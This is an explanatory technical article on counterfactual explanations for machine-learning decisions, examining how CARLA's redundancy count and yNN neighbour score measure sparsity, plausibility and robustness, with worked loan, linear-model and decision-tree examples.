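# Redundancy and yNN: measuring the sparsity and robustness of counterfactual explanations

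## Counterfactual explanations and what the two scores are meant to check

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have to differ for a machine-learning model to give a favourable decision. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to explain the outputs of models too complex to read directly. Most examples concern loans, insurance, parole or medical risk. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its usual form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a paper about European data-protection law. Their opening example is a borrower whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. People can follow such an explanation without understanding how the model works, even if it has millions of internal variables. Wachter and colleagues hoped it would help people understand a decision,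 contest it, or obtain a better one later.

A refusal usually has many possible counterfactual explanations, and different methods return different ones, so researchers need ways to compare them. Two of the scores they use, redundancy and yNN, come from *CARLA* (2021), a Python library by Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues for testing these methods side by side. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether an explanation really changes the decision and how small a change it requires. Redundancy and yNN measure faults that an explanation can have even when it changes the decision and requires only a small change.

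### One refused loan

*MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank whose model takes nine facts about a customer and returns the probability that she will not default. The bank lends if the probability is above 0.5. One customer is a 22-year-old woman who owns her home, has little in savings and wants to borrow 5,951 dollars over 48 months for a radio or television. Her probability is too low, so the bank turns her down. If she had asked for 4,000 dollars, with everything else the same, she would have received the loan. She would also have received the full 5,951 dollars by agreeing to repay it within 12 months.

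Her nine original values, with their unfavourable prediction, are called the factual. Changing only the 5,951 to 4,000 gives a counterfactual explanation, or "counterfactual" for short, and changing only the 48 months to 12 gives another. Recourse means the changes she could make to obtain the favourable outcome. In the first case, she would ask for 1,951 dollars less.

The counterfactual describes the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues stress that one can produce a counterfactual without knowing anything about cause and effect in the world. The customer learns that this model would have given a smaller loan a better score, but not whether a smaller loan would make her a safer borrower.

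### The search problem

Write $x$ for the factual, a list of $d$ numbers with one number for each feature (a feature is one item of data, such as age or credit amount), and $x'$ for a candidate counterfactual. The model $f$ turns any such list into a score between 0 and 1, and the prediction is favourable when the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$, here 0.5. Apart from small differences in notation, Pawelczyk and colleagues state the task as

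$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{A}(x).$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is a distance between the two lists, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of altered versions that the rules of the problem allow. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent search method for neural networks, gives examples of such rules. Location may have to stay fixed, age can move in only one direction, length of employment must stay within bounds, and type of employment must be one of the existing categories.

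Many methods solve a softer problem. Wachter and colleagues folded the first condition into the quantity to minimise:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The desired score is $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing it. They increased $\lambda$ in steps until the search came close enough to the target. Other implementations leave $\lambda$ fixed because, as Kinjo (2026) explains in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, the strict problem is often hard to solve and may have no solution with some models. But the minimum of the sum may not lie beyond the threshold, so, as Pal and colleagues point out, such a method can stop at a point that is close to the applicant but still on the wrong side. Finding the closest counterfactual, as the strict problem requires, is NP-hard for a common type of neural network. No known algorithm solves every case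 quickly as the network grows, so fast methods give approximate answers.

Since methods can fail in this way, benchmarks report a success rate, often called validity, which is the share of returned counterfactuals that actually change the prediction. Any report of distance has to include it, because a method that returned every applicant's data unchanged would achieve a perfect distance of zero without changing any predictions.

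### Measuring the size of a change

The L0 distance is the number of features that differ between factual and counterfactual. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the differences:

$$\|x - x'\|_0 = \#\{\,j : x_j \neq x'_j\,\}, \qquad \|x - x'\|_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |x_j - x'_j|.$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues divide both by $d$, which turns L0 into the fraction of features changed and L1 into the average change per feature.

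Each of the loan applicant's two counterfactuals changes one feature, so each has an L0 distance of 1. Their L1 distances differ, but which counterfactual is closer depends on the units. In raw numbers, the first changes the credit amount by 1,951 dollars and the second changes the duration by 36 months, so the second looks much closer. If credit amounts in the bank's data span 20,000 dollars and durations span 60 months, dividing each difference by its feature's span gives about 0.10 for the smaller loan and 0.60 for the shorter one, which reverses the order. Redelmeier and colleagues scale numerical features by their range in this way. Wachter and colleagues divide by the median absolute deviation, a measure of a feature's typical spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

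The choice of distance also affects how many features a search changes. Under squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of the differences, a one-unit change to one feature adds 1 to the distance, while half-unit changes to two features add 0.25 each, or 0.5 together. Spreading a change over many features therefore gives a smaller distance. Under L1 both options add 1, so the search tends to put the whole change where it moves the score most per unit. Wachter and colleagues preferred L1 partly because people find an explanation easier to understand when it changes only a few features.

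L0 alone is a crude measure because it ignores how much each feature changes. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) note in *NICE* that advice to earn 200 dollars more and advice to earn 10,000 dollars more have the same L0 distance, though any applicant would prefer the first.

### Why a small distance is not enough

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets, states that success and closeness alone often lead to unrealistic or impractical explanations.

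A counterfactual may contain changes that do not affect the prediction. For example, a method might return a version of the applicant's data with a credit amount of 4,000 dollars and with "furniture" instead of "radio/TV" as the purpose of the loan. If the smaller amount is enough by itself, the change of purpose is unnecessary, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that the purpose counted against her. A true minimum of the L0 or L1 distance would not normally contain such a change, because restoring the factual value would shorten the distance and keep the favourable prediction. But practical methods often stop short of the minimum, and some build the counterfactual with a neural network that reconstructs all features at once, so some values change unnecessarily. The distance alone does not reveal this, since an L0 distance of 2 could mean two necessary changes or one necessary and one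 unnecessary change.

A counterfactual may also describe a person unlike anyone in the data. Wachter and colleagues found this with a model that predicted first-year law-school grades from an entrance-exam score, an earlier grade-point average and race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. They searched for the smallest change, in unscaled squared Euclidean distance, that would bring each student's prediction to the average. The search returned values for race such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search instead returned grade-point averages outside the normal range of 0 to 4, changing one student's from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Rescaling the features brought the grade-point averages back into a normal range, but race still had to be constrained to 0 or 1.

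Better scaling does not remove the underlying cause, which is that neither the penalty nor the distance in the formula takes into account where real people's data lie. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) solved a simple case exactly, a linear model on normally distributed data. They found that, under common settings, the counterfactuals the formula favours can lie entirely in a region where almost no data occur. Limits on single features help only partly, because ordinary values can still form a bizarre combination. For example, Redelmeier and colleagues mention counterfactuals that push two positively correlated features in opposite directions.

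Wachter and colleagues drew a similar warning from image recognition, where a change too small for the eye to notice can make a classifier give a completely different answer. The altered image seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original.

Redundancy is a check for unnecessary changes. It counts the changed features that can be set back to their factual values, one at a time, without losing the favourable prediction.

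yNN is a check on the counterfactual's surroundings. It is the share of the nearest data points, usually five, that the model also classifies favourably, averaged over all the counterfactuals under test.

### Sparsity, plausibility and robustness

Researchers use the two scores as evidence of broader qualities, but the terms for those qualities are less settled. Brughmans and colleagues illustrate the main terms with a 39-year-old applicant who earns 32,000 dollars and whose loan the model would grant if the income were 40,000.

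Sparsity concerns how few features differ between the factual and the counterfactual. Advice to earn 8,000 dollars more is sparser than advice to earn somewhat more and also wait a few years. Confusingly, some authors use "sparsity" for the number of features changed, so a lower value means a sparser explanation in the usual sense. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the word this way.

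Plausibility is the counterfactual's resemblance to real data. Advice to wait until the age of 140 alters only one feature, and it is useless.

A counterfactual explanation is robust if the favourable prediction still holds when the model, the input or the change the person makes varies slightly. In the example, the applicant gets her raise of 8,000 dollars and goes back to the bank, but it has since switched to a different model and refuses her again.

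Kinjo's formulas make the difference between plausibility and robustness easy to see:

$$\mathrm{Plu}(x') = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N_q(x')} \|x' - x_i\|, \qquad \mathrm{Rb}(x') = P_{\delta}\bigl[\,\ell\bigl(f(x' + \delta),\, y^*\bigr) \le \varepsilon\,\bigr].$$

The plausibility score is the average distance from the counterfactual to its $q$ nearest training points, so lower is better. The robustness score is the probability that the counterfactual still succeeds after a small random disturbance $\delta$, where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction falls short of the desired outcome $y^*$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall. The training points appear only in the plausibility formula, and the model $f$ only in the robustness formula. *CONFEX* (2025) also measures the two separately, using an outlier test for plausibility and a measure of stability when the counterfactual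 itself shifts a little.

Computing yNN requires the neighbouring data points and the model's predictions for them, and authors disagree about what the result measures. Pawelczyk and colleagues present it as a measure of data support, meaning the presence of real, favourably classified people close to the counterfactual. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024) treats yNN as a measure of plausibility, and treats redundancy and the L0 distance as measures of sparsity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the neighbour test among measures of how realistic a counterfactual is, and has a separate entry for checking counterfactuals against other models.

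Redelmeier and colleagues instead describe yNN as a measure of how close a counterfactual lies to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction switches from unfavourable to favourable. They say it captures the model's sensitivity and has little to do with how valuable the counterfactual is to the person who receives it. This description fits robustness much better than plausibility.

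The confusion is understandable because plausibility and robustness often occur together. A counterfactual chosen only for closeness may lie where data are scarce and models are uncertain, so a replacement model may well classify it differently. Brughmans and colleagues therefore treat plausibility as one way to avoid problems when a bank changes its model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) similarly describes a thought experiment in which a counterfactual with data support is more robust than the closest one available to a rejected applicant. But this argument depends on what a different model would predict at that point, and yNN uses only the current model's predictions.

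## How the redundancy count finds unnecessary feature changes

Redundancy is the easier of the two scores to compute, because it requires no neighbouring data. Its only inputs are the factual, the counterfactual and the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues test the changed features in turn:

1. Set one changed feature of the counterfactual back to its factual value.
2. Ask the model for a prediction on the resulting data.
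3. If the prediction is still favourable, add one to the count.
4. Return the feature to its counterfactual value and go on to the next changed feature.

Write $C$ for the set of changed features and $x'_{(j)}$ for the counterfactual with feature $j$ alone set back. The redundancy of the counterfactual is then

$$R(x, x') = \#\{\, j \in C : f(x'_{(j)}) > \theta \,\}.$$

The counterfactual that lowers the loan applicant's credit amount and needlessly changes the purpose of her loan has a redundancy of 1, because only the purpose can be restored to its original value without changing the counterfactual's prediction. A benchmark averages this number over all the counterfactuals it tests, and a lower average is better.

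The redundancy count cannot exceed the number of changed features. A successful counterfactual with one change always has a redundancy of zero, because undoing that change restores the original input and its unwanted prediction.

### Two ambiguities in the published description

Pawelczyk and colleagues write that they repeat the test over all dimensions of the input vector. Read literally, that includes features the counterfactual never changed. Setting one of these features back to its original value does nothing, so the prediction would stay favourable and each of them would add one to the count.

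The library's own output rules this reading out. CARLA's *Benchmarking*, a tutorial notebook, applies the scores to Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records on which the model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It prints these values for the first five counterfactuals:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
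| 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |

Adult has 20 inputs after Pawelczyk and colleagues' processing, so the second counterfactual leaves 12 unchanged. A count that included them would be at least 12 instead of 3, so the library must skip unchanged features.

The redundancy count tests each feature separately, changing it back to its factual value while the others keep their counterfactual values. The paper describes flipping the values back "successively", which could also mean that each feature stays at its factual value while the next is tested, but in the paper's formula for testing the second feature, the first has its counterfactual value. Redelmeier and colleagues, who used the library for their own comparison, confirm that a redundancy of two means either of two features could be changed back on its own, but not necessarily both at once.

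According to a footnote in the original paper, the count does not consider all possible subsets of changes. A counterfactual with ten changes therefore needs only ten extra predictions, even though those changes have 1,024 possible combinations. But reversing changes one at a time can give a misleading count, as a linear model shows.

### The count in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, changing that feature from $x_j$ to $x'_j$ adds $a_j = w_j(x'_j - x_j)$ to the score, whatever the other features are. Let $s(x)$ be the score of the factual and $t$ the threshold. The counterfactual's score and its margin, the amount by which it exceeds the threshold, are

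$$s(x') = s(x) + \sum_{j \in C} a_j, \qquad m = s(x') - t > 0.$$

Setting feature $j$ back lowers the score by $a_j$. The prediction stays favourable exactly when this loss is smaller than the margin, so

$$R = \#\{\, j \in C : a_j < m \,\}.$$

A change that lowers the score has a negative $a_j$ and always counts as redundant. The formula also works for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, as long as one measures the margin on the sum rather than the probability.

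Redundancy depends on how far the counterfactual goes past the decision boundary as well as on which features it changes, because the margin appears in the formula. Suppose the applicant is 1.5 points short of the threshold and the counterfactual makes two changes worth 1 point each. The margin is 0.5, and undoing either change would put the applicant back below the threshold, so redundancy is 0. If both changes are doubled to 2 points each, the margin grows to 2.5 and redundancy rises to 2, even though the same two features change. Either change would now be enough alone, but halving both would also bring the count back to zero.

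The count can also jump. If ten changes are worth 1 point each and the applicant was 9.5 points short, the margin is 0.5 and redundancy is 0. If she was 8.5 points short, the margin is 1.5 and redundancy is 10, although only one of the ten changes can be dropped. A method that stops just past the boundary can therefore have a low count while changing every feature, as happens in the 2026 DASH experiment.

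A count of zero does have a clear meaning in a linear model: it implies that the counterfactual is irreducible, so that no group of changes can go without losing the favourable prediction. If redundancy is zero, every $a_j$ is at least as large as $m$, and $m$ is positive. Removing any group $S$ of changes then lowers the score by

$$\sum_{j \in S} a_j \;\ge\; m,$$

which brings it down to the threshold or below. The reverse implication holds for every model, linear or not, since a counterfactual from which no group can go has no single change that can go either.

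### When the count is too high

Suppose a model gives the factual a score of 0 and accepts anyone above 1.5. The counterfactual asks for a smaller loan, which adds 2 points, a shorter term, which adds 1, and larger savings, which add 1. Its score is 4 and its margin 2.5. All three contributions are below 2.5, so redundancy is 3. Yet undoing all three changes gives back the refused application. The scores of all the combinations show what can really go:

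| Changes kept | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan, shorter term, larger savings | 4 | favourable |
| Smaller loan, shorter term | 3 | favourable |
| Smaller loan, larger savings | 3 | favourable |
| Shorter term, larger savings | 2 | favourable |
| Smaller loan | 2 | favourable |
| Shorter term | 1 | unfavourable |
| Larger savings | 1 | unfavourable |
| None | 0 | unfavourable |

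When changes are removed cumulatively, with each one left out for good if the prediction doesn't change, the result depends on the order. If the smaller loan is removed first, the score falls to 2 and neither of the other changes can be removed, which leaves the shorter term and the larger savings. If the shorter term or the larger savings is removed first, the other can be removed too, but the smaller loan has to stay. Four of the six possible orders end with the smaller loan alone, and two end with the other two changes.

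Neither result contains a change that can be removed, but only the smaller loan alone has the fewest changes possible. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) calls a valid set "minimal" if it has no smaller valid set inside it, and "minimum" if no other valid set has fewer members. In a linear model, one can find the smallest explanation by removing the changes that contribute least first, and stopping when the next removal would lose the favourable prediction.

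The smallest explanation in the table is the smallest only among those that use the counterfactual's own values. If the counterfactual had contained just the shorter term and the larger savings, redundancy would have been zero because neither change could be removed. But an increase in savings twice as large would have added 2 points and been enough alone. Resetting features to their factual values cannot find that option.

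The same overcount arises with decision trees. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) explains a neural network that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. Near one member, whom the network classifies as a Democrat, the paper approximates the network with three small decision trees that decide by majority. Reversing the member's vote on a physician-fee freeze switches one tree to "Republican", reversing the vote on aid to El Salvador switches another, and reversing the vote on education spending switches the third. Any two of these reversals change the overall prediction. A counterfactual that reversed all three votes would therefore have a redundancy of 3, because any one reversal could be undone without losing the new prediction, but only one reversal is surplus. The paper lists four irreducible explanations for this member, which are the three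 pairs of these votes and a fourth pair that combines aid to El Salvador with a vote on the MX missile.

A redundancy count above zero proves that a shorter explanation exists, because at least one feature change can be removed. The count does not show how many changes can be removed at the same time.

### When the count is too low

Outside linear models, even a count of zero can be wrong. Consider a model with three features that each take the value 0 or 1, and let the prediction be favourable if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3$. The factual is $(0,0,0)$ and the counterfactual is $(1,1,1)$. Setting the features back one at a time gives three unfavourable predictions:

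- $(0,1,1)$ is unfavourable because $x_1$ is 0.
- $(1,0,1)$ is unfavourable because $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ.
- $(1,1,0)$ is unfavourable for the same reason.

Redundancy is 0 even though not all three changes were necessary. Since $(1,0,0)$ is favourable, changing $x_1$ alone would have been enough. Undoing either of the other two changes by itself makes the outcome unfavourable, and the test doesn't check what happens when both are undone together.

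This error cannot occur if adding further changes never spoils a favourable prediction. If some smaller group of the changes were enough, undoing any change outside the group would leave the whole group in place. The prediction would then stay favourable, and the count would be at least 1. So under this condition, a count of zero means that no smaller group is enough.

Barceló and colleagues use this argument for sufficient reasons, a different type of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of a person's current feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Fixing more values cannot undo that guarantee, so removing one value at a time is enough to check that a sufficient reason is minimal. Sets of changes lack this property, as the three-feature example shows, so the same check cannot establish that a counterfactual from an arbitrary model is minimal.

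Features often interact in the complex models that people want explained. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) gives a loan example in which a higher salary has a large effect on the score only after the applicant's sex and state of residence have also changed. That interaction does not itself produce a false zero, because a false zero requires some changes to cancel one another's harm, as $x_2$ and $x_3$ do.

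### Features that depend on one another

Redelmeier and colleagues consider redundancy the least important of the nine measures they describe, because it ignores dependence between features. They argue that reporting a redundancy of one may mislead if two dependent features change.

Pawelczyk and colleagues use income and tenure, the time someone has spent in a job, as an example of dependent features. Suppose a counterfactual gives an applicant a higher income and three more years of tenure, and the model hardly uses tenure. Restoring her original tenure leaves the prediction favourable, so redundancy is 1. But if people in her profession get raises only with seniority, the extra years made the counterfactual realistic, and removing them leaves a raise that she cannot get. The test also becomes less reliable, because it depends on the model's prediction for someone with a high income and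 short tenure, and the training data may contain hardly anyone like that.

How serious this objection is depends on what the explanation is for. If the applicant wants to know what the model based its decision on, the count correctly shows that the extra tenure was not needed to change the decision, however closely tenure and income are correlated. That could help her contest a refusal. If she wants to know how to get approved, the objection is sound, and a lower count may mean worse advice.

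Pawelczyk and colleagues call redundancy particularly important for methods that treat features as independent. Such a method doesn't change tenure to keep the combination of features realistic, so an extra change to tenure is probably a by-product of its search. Other methods learn how features vary together and change them jointly, so their redundancy count includes both changes that keep the combination realistic and by-products of the search.

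One could adapt the test to reverse changes to dependent features together, or to accept a reversal only if the result still resembles real people. Either version would need information about which features belong together. The existing count doesn't need this information, so it is easy to apply but open to this objection.

### Categories, tiny changes and unequal totals

One-hot encoding can distort the count. It gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest, so a change from "married" to "single" alters two columns. Setting back only one of them produces someone who is both married and single, or neither. Meulemeester and colleagues point out the same problem in SHAP, a method for scoring the importance of features, which can also query the model about people who are both married and single.

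This error can make the redundancy score too high or too low. Suppose a linear model gives the "married" and "single" columns the same weight of 0.3, so switching between them has no net effect. If the counterfactual clears the decision threshold by 0.5, reverting either column alone changes the output by only 0.3 and leaves the decision the same. Both columns therefore count as redundant, and one unnecessary change adds 2 to the score. A nonlinear model might reject any application that does not have exactly one marital status. Reverting either column alone would then lead to a rejection, so the same unnecessary change adds 0.

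The remedy is to treat all of a categorical feature's columns as one feature and reset them at the same time. Zhu and You's (2026) *xai-cola*, a software library that removes surplus changes from counterfactuals, similarly calculates importance for original features rather than separate columns, so that the results refer to things a user could change. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoided the problem by reducing every categorical feature to two values, the most frequent one and everything else, such as "US" and "Non-US", because several of the methods could not handle more than two. With this approach, a change from one country outside the US to another does not register.

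Tiny numerical changes also inflate the count. A change in age from 22 to 22.01 will almost always count as redundant because it hardly moves the score. Methods that reconstruct all features with a neural network produce many such changes, because the network seldom reproduces a value exactly. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that imprecise reconstruction is why two methods of this type change so many features, so they find the methods' high redundancy unsurprising.

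*CounterNet* (2021) offers a partial remedy called second-order sparsity, which ignores small changes in continuous features before counting how many features differ. The same step could precede a redundancy count, but someone would have to choose a cutoff for small changes and check the model's prediction again after undoing them. For example, suppose a linear model's score clears the decision threshold by 0.05, and twenty small changes each contribute 0.01. Undoing any one of them would keep the favourable prediction, but undoing all twenty would lower the score by 0.2 and lose it.

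Redundancy is also hard to compare between counterfactuals because it is a raw number, not a share. In the notebook's output, the first, fourth and fifth counterfactuals all have a redundancy of 6, but they change 10, 11 and 8 features, so their redundant shares are 60, 55 and 75 per cent. Totals from different datasets are even harder to compare. Adult has 20 inputs, while Give Me Some Credit, another dataset that Pawelczyk and colleagues use, has 11, so its highest possible count is lower. Dividing by the number of changes would help with both problems, but it would not correct the overcount. The example with three loan changes would have a redundant share of 100 per cent, even though at most two of the changes can be removed.

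### More thorough checks and their cost

Stronger tests need more predictions. For a counterfactual with $K$ changes, the simplest options compare as follows:

| Check | Predictions needed | For $K = 11$ | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time count | $K$ | 11 | Which changes can go individually |
| Repeated removal | at most $K(K+1)/2$ | 66 | A shorter counterfactual with zero redundancy |
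| All combinations | $2^K$ | 2,048 | Every irreducible set, and the smallest one |

Repeated removal takes out one redundant change, tests the remaining changes again, and continues until no more can be removed. The changes it removes can all be left out together, which is not guaranteed for those in the ordinary count. But it may not find the smallest explanation, and in the three-feature example it would stop immediately because no single change can be removed on its own.

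Working in the other direction can help. Meulemeester and colleagues describe a greedy procedure that starts from the factual and, at each step, makes the remaining change that raises the score most. The computation it needs grows with $K^2$. It would cross the threshold with its first change in both the loan example (the smaller loan) and the three-feature example ($x_1$). It can still overlook two changes that help only in combination.

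Meulemeester and colleagues include irreducibility in their definition of a counterfactual explanation, and their Constellation chart lets users check for it. The chart plots the model's score for every combination of the proposed changes, so a user can see whether a smaller group of changes would cross the threshold. Their example makes four changes to an applicant: age from 20 to 30, salary from $1,500 to $2,200, sex from male to female, and state from New York to California. Four changes have 16 combinations, but the number doubles with each further change, so 20 changes would require more than a million predictions.

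From the same predictions they calculate CounterShapley values, which divide the rise in the score among the changes. Each value is the average effect of one change over all the orders in which one could make the changes:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{V \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|V|!\,(K-|V|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[s(V \cup \{i\}) - s(V)\bigr],$$

where $s(V)$ is the score after making only the changes in $V$. In the example, the change of sex accounts for 40.6 per cent of the rise and the higher salary for 23.2 per cent.

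CounterShapley values are a poor test for unnecessary changes, because a change can contribute to the score without being necessary. In the loan example with contributions of 2, 1 and 1, the CounterShapley values are also 2, 1 and 1, although the two smaller changes can both be removed. In the three-feature example, scoring a favourable prediction as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0 gives $x_1$ a value of 2/3 and each of the unnecessary changes a value of 1/6. These averages do not show that changing $x_1$ is enough, although the underlying list of combinations does.

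Importance values can still guide a search for a shorter explanation. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) presents COLA, a procedure that shortens the output of any counterfactual method. COLA pairs the original data with the counterfactuals so that the total change is small, calculates how much each feature contributes to the difference in prediction, and keeps a limited number of changes, favouring those with large contributions. It resets the other features to their factual values. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so COLA approximates it. Across four datasets, twelve models and five counterfactual methods, it achieved the same effect on the predictions with 26 to 45 per cent of the original changes.

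Zhu and You's library implements a version of this procedure. For neural networks, it removed between 8.2 and 45.3 per cent of the changes, depending on the counterfactual method and on whether the data concerned German credit applications or criminal reoffending. Such results directly measure how many changes one can remove together, but they are cautious estimates because a better selection might have removed more.

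Exact methods give more certain results but apply in fewer cases. Boumazouza and colleagues translate a model into a logical formula and list every irreducible set of changes with a satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. Their method requires features with two values. When a model is too complex to translate, they train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to imitate it near the person in question and translate the forest instead. The sets of changes are then irreducible for the forest, whose predictions may differ from the original model's. The forests' average accuracy was 93 to 99 per cent on seven of eight tasks and 82 per cent on a breast-cancer dataset.

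Boumazouza and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 black or white pixels. The solver found the first explanations quickly, but one image had 640,868 irreducible explanations, and some searches reached the 600-second time limit. On a small dataset named MONKS, the solver found an average of 15 explanations in 0.03 seconds. Hundreds of thousands of explanations are too many to read, so the researchers propose ranking them, for example by length.

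Finding only the smallest set avoids the long list but can be just as hard. Barceló and colleagues prove this for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the majority label of its closest training examples. When features have two values, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given number of changes is NP-complete, so this problem also has no known algorithm that is always fast. In practice, modern solvers can often solve it quickly. For classifiers that use a single nearest neighbour, they computed explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In one explanation, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 4 made the classifier label it a 9.

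## How the yNN score checks a counterfactual's neighbours

A classifier returns a prediction for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Some of those predictions are only side effects of training. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues warned that a counterfactual method may present such a side effect as an explanation. They trained two classifiers on a two-feature version of iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and both reached an accuracy of 0.78 on held-out flowers. One classifier predicted one class in a small square in the middle of another class's region. The other assigned a corner to a class even though all the training data lay far away. Such regions do little harm to accuracy because few real cases fall in them, but a search for the nearest change of prediction can easily end in one. Laugel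 and colleagues give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation not based on existing medical cases would be useless and perhaps dangerous.

### Paths to the training data

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a training point that the model classifies correctly, and the prediction stays the same all along the path. Write $a$ for the training point, $h$ for the path and $f_b$ for the model's yes-or-no prediction, which is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. The conditions are

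$$h(0) = a, \qquad h(1) = x', \qquad f_b(h(t)) = f_b(x') \;\text{ for all } t \in [0,1].$$

A loan applicant's counterfactual is justified if one could gradually change it into a real customer who deserved a loan and got one, with the model approving every version in between. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a separate region where the model approves loans but which contains no such customer.

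Nobody can check every point on a continuous path through a black-box model, so the researchers replace the path with a chain of points. Every point in the chain must have the same prediction as the counterfactual, and every step must be shorter than a small distance $\epsilon$. Their test looks for unjustified regions around one factual:

1. Find the nearest training point that belongs to the other class and that the model classifies correctly. Its distance from the factual sets the radius of a ball around the factual.
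2. Sample many points evenly within the ball, and keep those that the model assigns to the other class.
3. Link points that are less than $\epsilon$ apart. Every sampled point that a chain connects to the training point is justified.
4. If some groups of points remain unconnected, sample further out, as far as the next training point of the other class, and try again. A group that stops growing without reaching a training point is unjustified.

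The result depends on the sampling. With too few points, the test can miss a small pocket, and if $\epsilon$ is too large, a chain can jump over a narrow strip where the prediction differs.

Laugel and colleagues ran the test on four datasets, mostly with random forests of 200 trees. They then selected the riskiest cases, in which more than a quarter of the nearby points with the other prediction were unjustified, and applied three counterfactual methods to them. HCLS looks within a set distance for the point that the model assigns to the other class most confidently. Growing Spheres samples further and further from the factual until the prediction changes. LORE tries to change as few features as possible. The last three columns give the share of justified counterfactuals in the riskiest cases:

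| Data and classifier | Cases with unjustified points nearby | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial data), random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

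Unjustified regions were common, but the methods usually produced counterfactuals outside them. On the reoffending data, such regions lay near 81 per cent of the cases, yet at least 94 per cent of the counterfactuals were justified even in the riskiest cases. The researchers suggest that HCLS and LORE did slightly better than Growing Spheres because they do not require the shortest distance, so their counterfactuals can lie beyond the unjustified regions close to the factual.

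Whether unjustified counterfactuals occur also depends on the type of model. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression and the single-nearest-neighbour classifier never produce them. With logistic regression, the favourable inputs all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a straight line connects any two of them without crossing it. With a single-nearest-neighbour classifier, the training point closest to the counterfactual remains the closest along the whole straight line between the two.

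A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. Under a linear model, the law-school counterfactual with an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 would be justified, because justification sets no limit on the length of the path.

### From a path to five neighbours

Pawelczyk and colleagues cite this work for the idea that counterfactuals should be close to favourably classified people. Their score for this, yNN, is much simpler than the path test:

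$$\mathrm{yNN} = 1 - \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{j \in \mathrm{kNN}(x'_i)} \bigl| f_b(x'_i) - f_b(x_j) \bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of successful counterfactuals, $x'_i$ is one of them, and $\mathrm{kNN}(x'_i)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest data points, with $k = 5$. The term between the bars is 0 if the counterfactual and a given neighbour receive the same prediction, and 1 otherwise.

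A successful counterfactual always has $f_b(x'_i) = 1$, so each neighbour with an unfavourable prediction adds 1 to the sum and each favourable neighbour adds 0. If $m_i$ of the $k$ neighbours are favourable, the inner sum is $k - m_i$, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{yNN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{k}.$$

The yNN score is the average share of favourable neighbours across counterfactuals. Redelmeier and colleagues illustrate it with two counterfactuals. One is near the decision boundary and has two favourable neighbours out of five, so it scores 0.4. The other is further from the boundary and has five out of five, so it scores 1. The average is 0.7. The original formula gives the same answer, since three of the ten neighbours are classified differently from their counterfactual and 1 − 3/10 is 0.7.

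The same average yNN can come from very different sets of counterfactuals. CARLA's tutorial notebook prints a single yNN of 0.21 for 100 counterfactuals, all of them successful. Each has five neighbours, so 105 of the 500 neighbours are favourable. Perhaps nearly every counterfactual has one favourable neighbour, or perhaps 21 have five each and the other 79 have none. The difference matters to someone choosing a method, because in the second case about a fifth of the applicants would receive a well-supported explanation and the rest an unsupported one.

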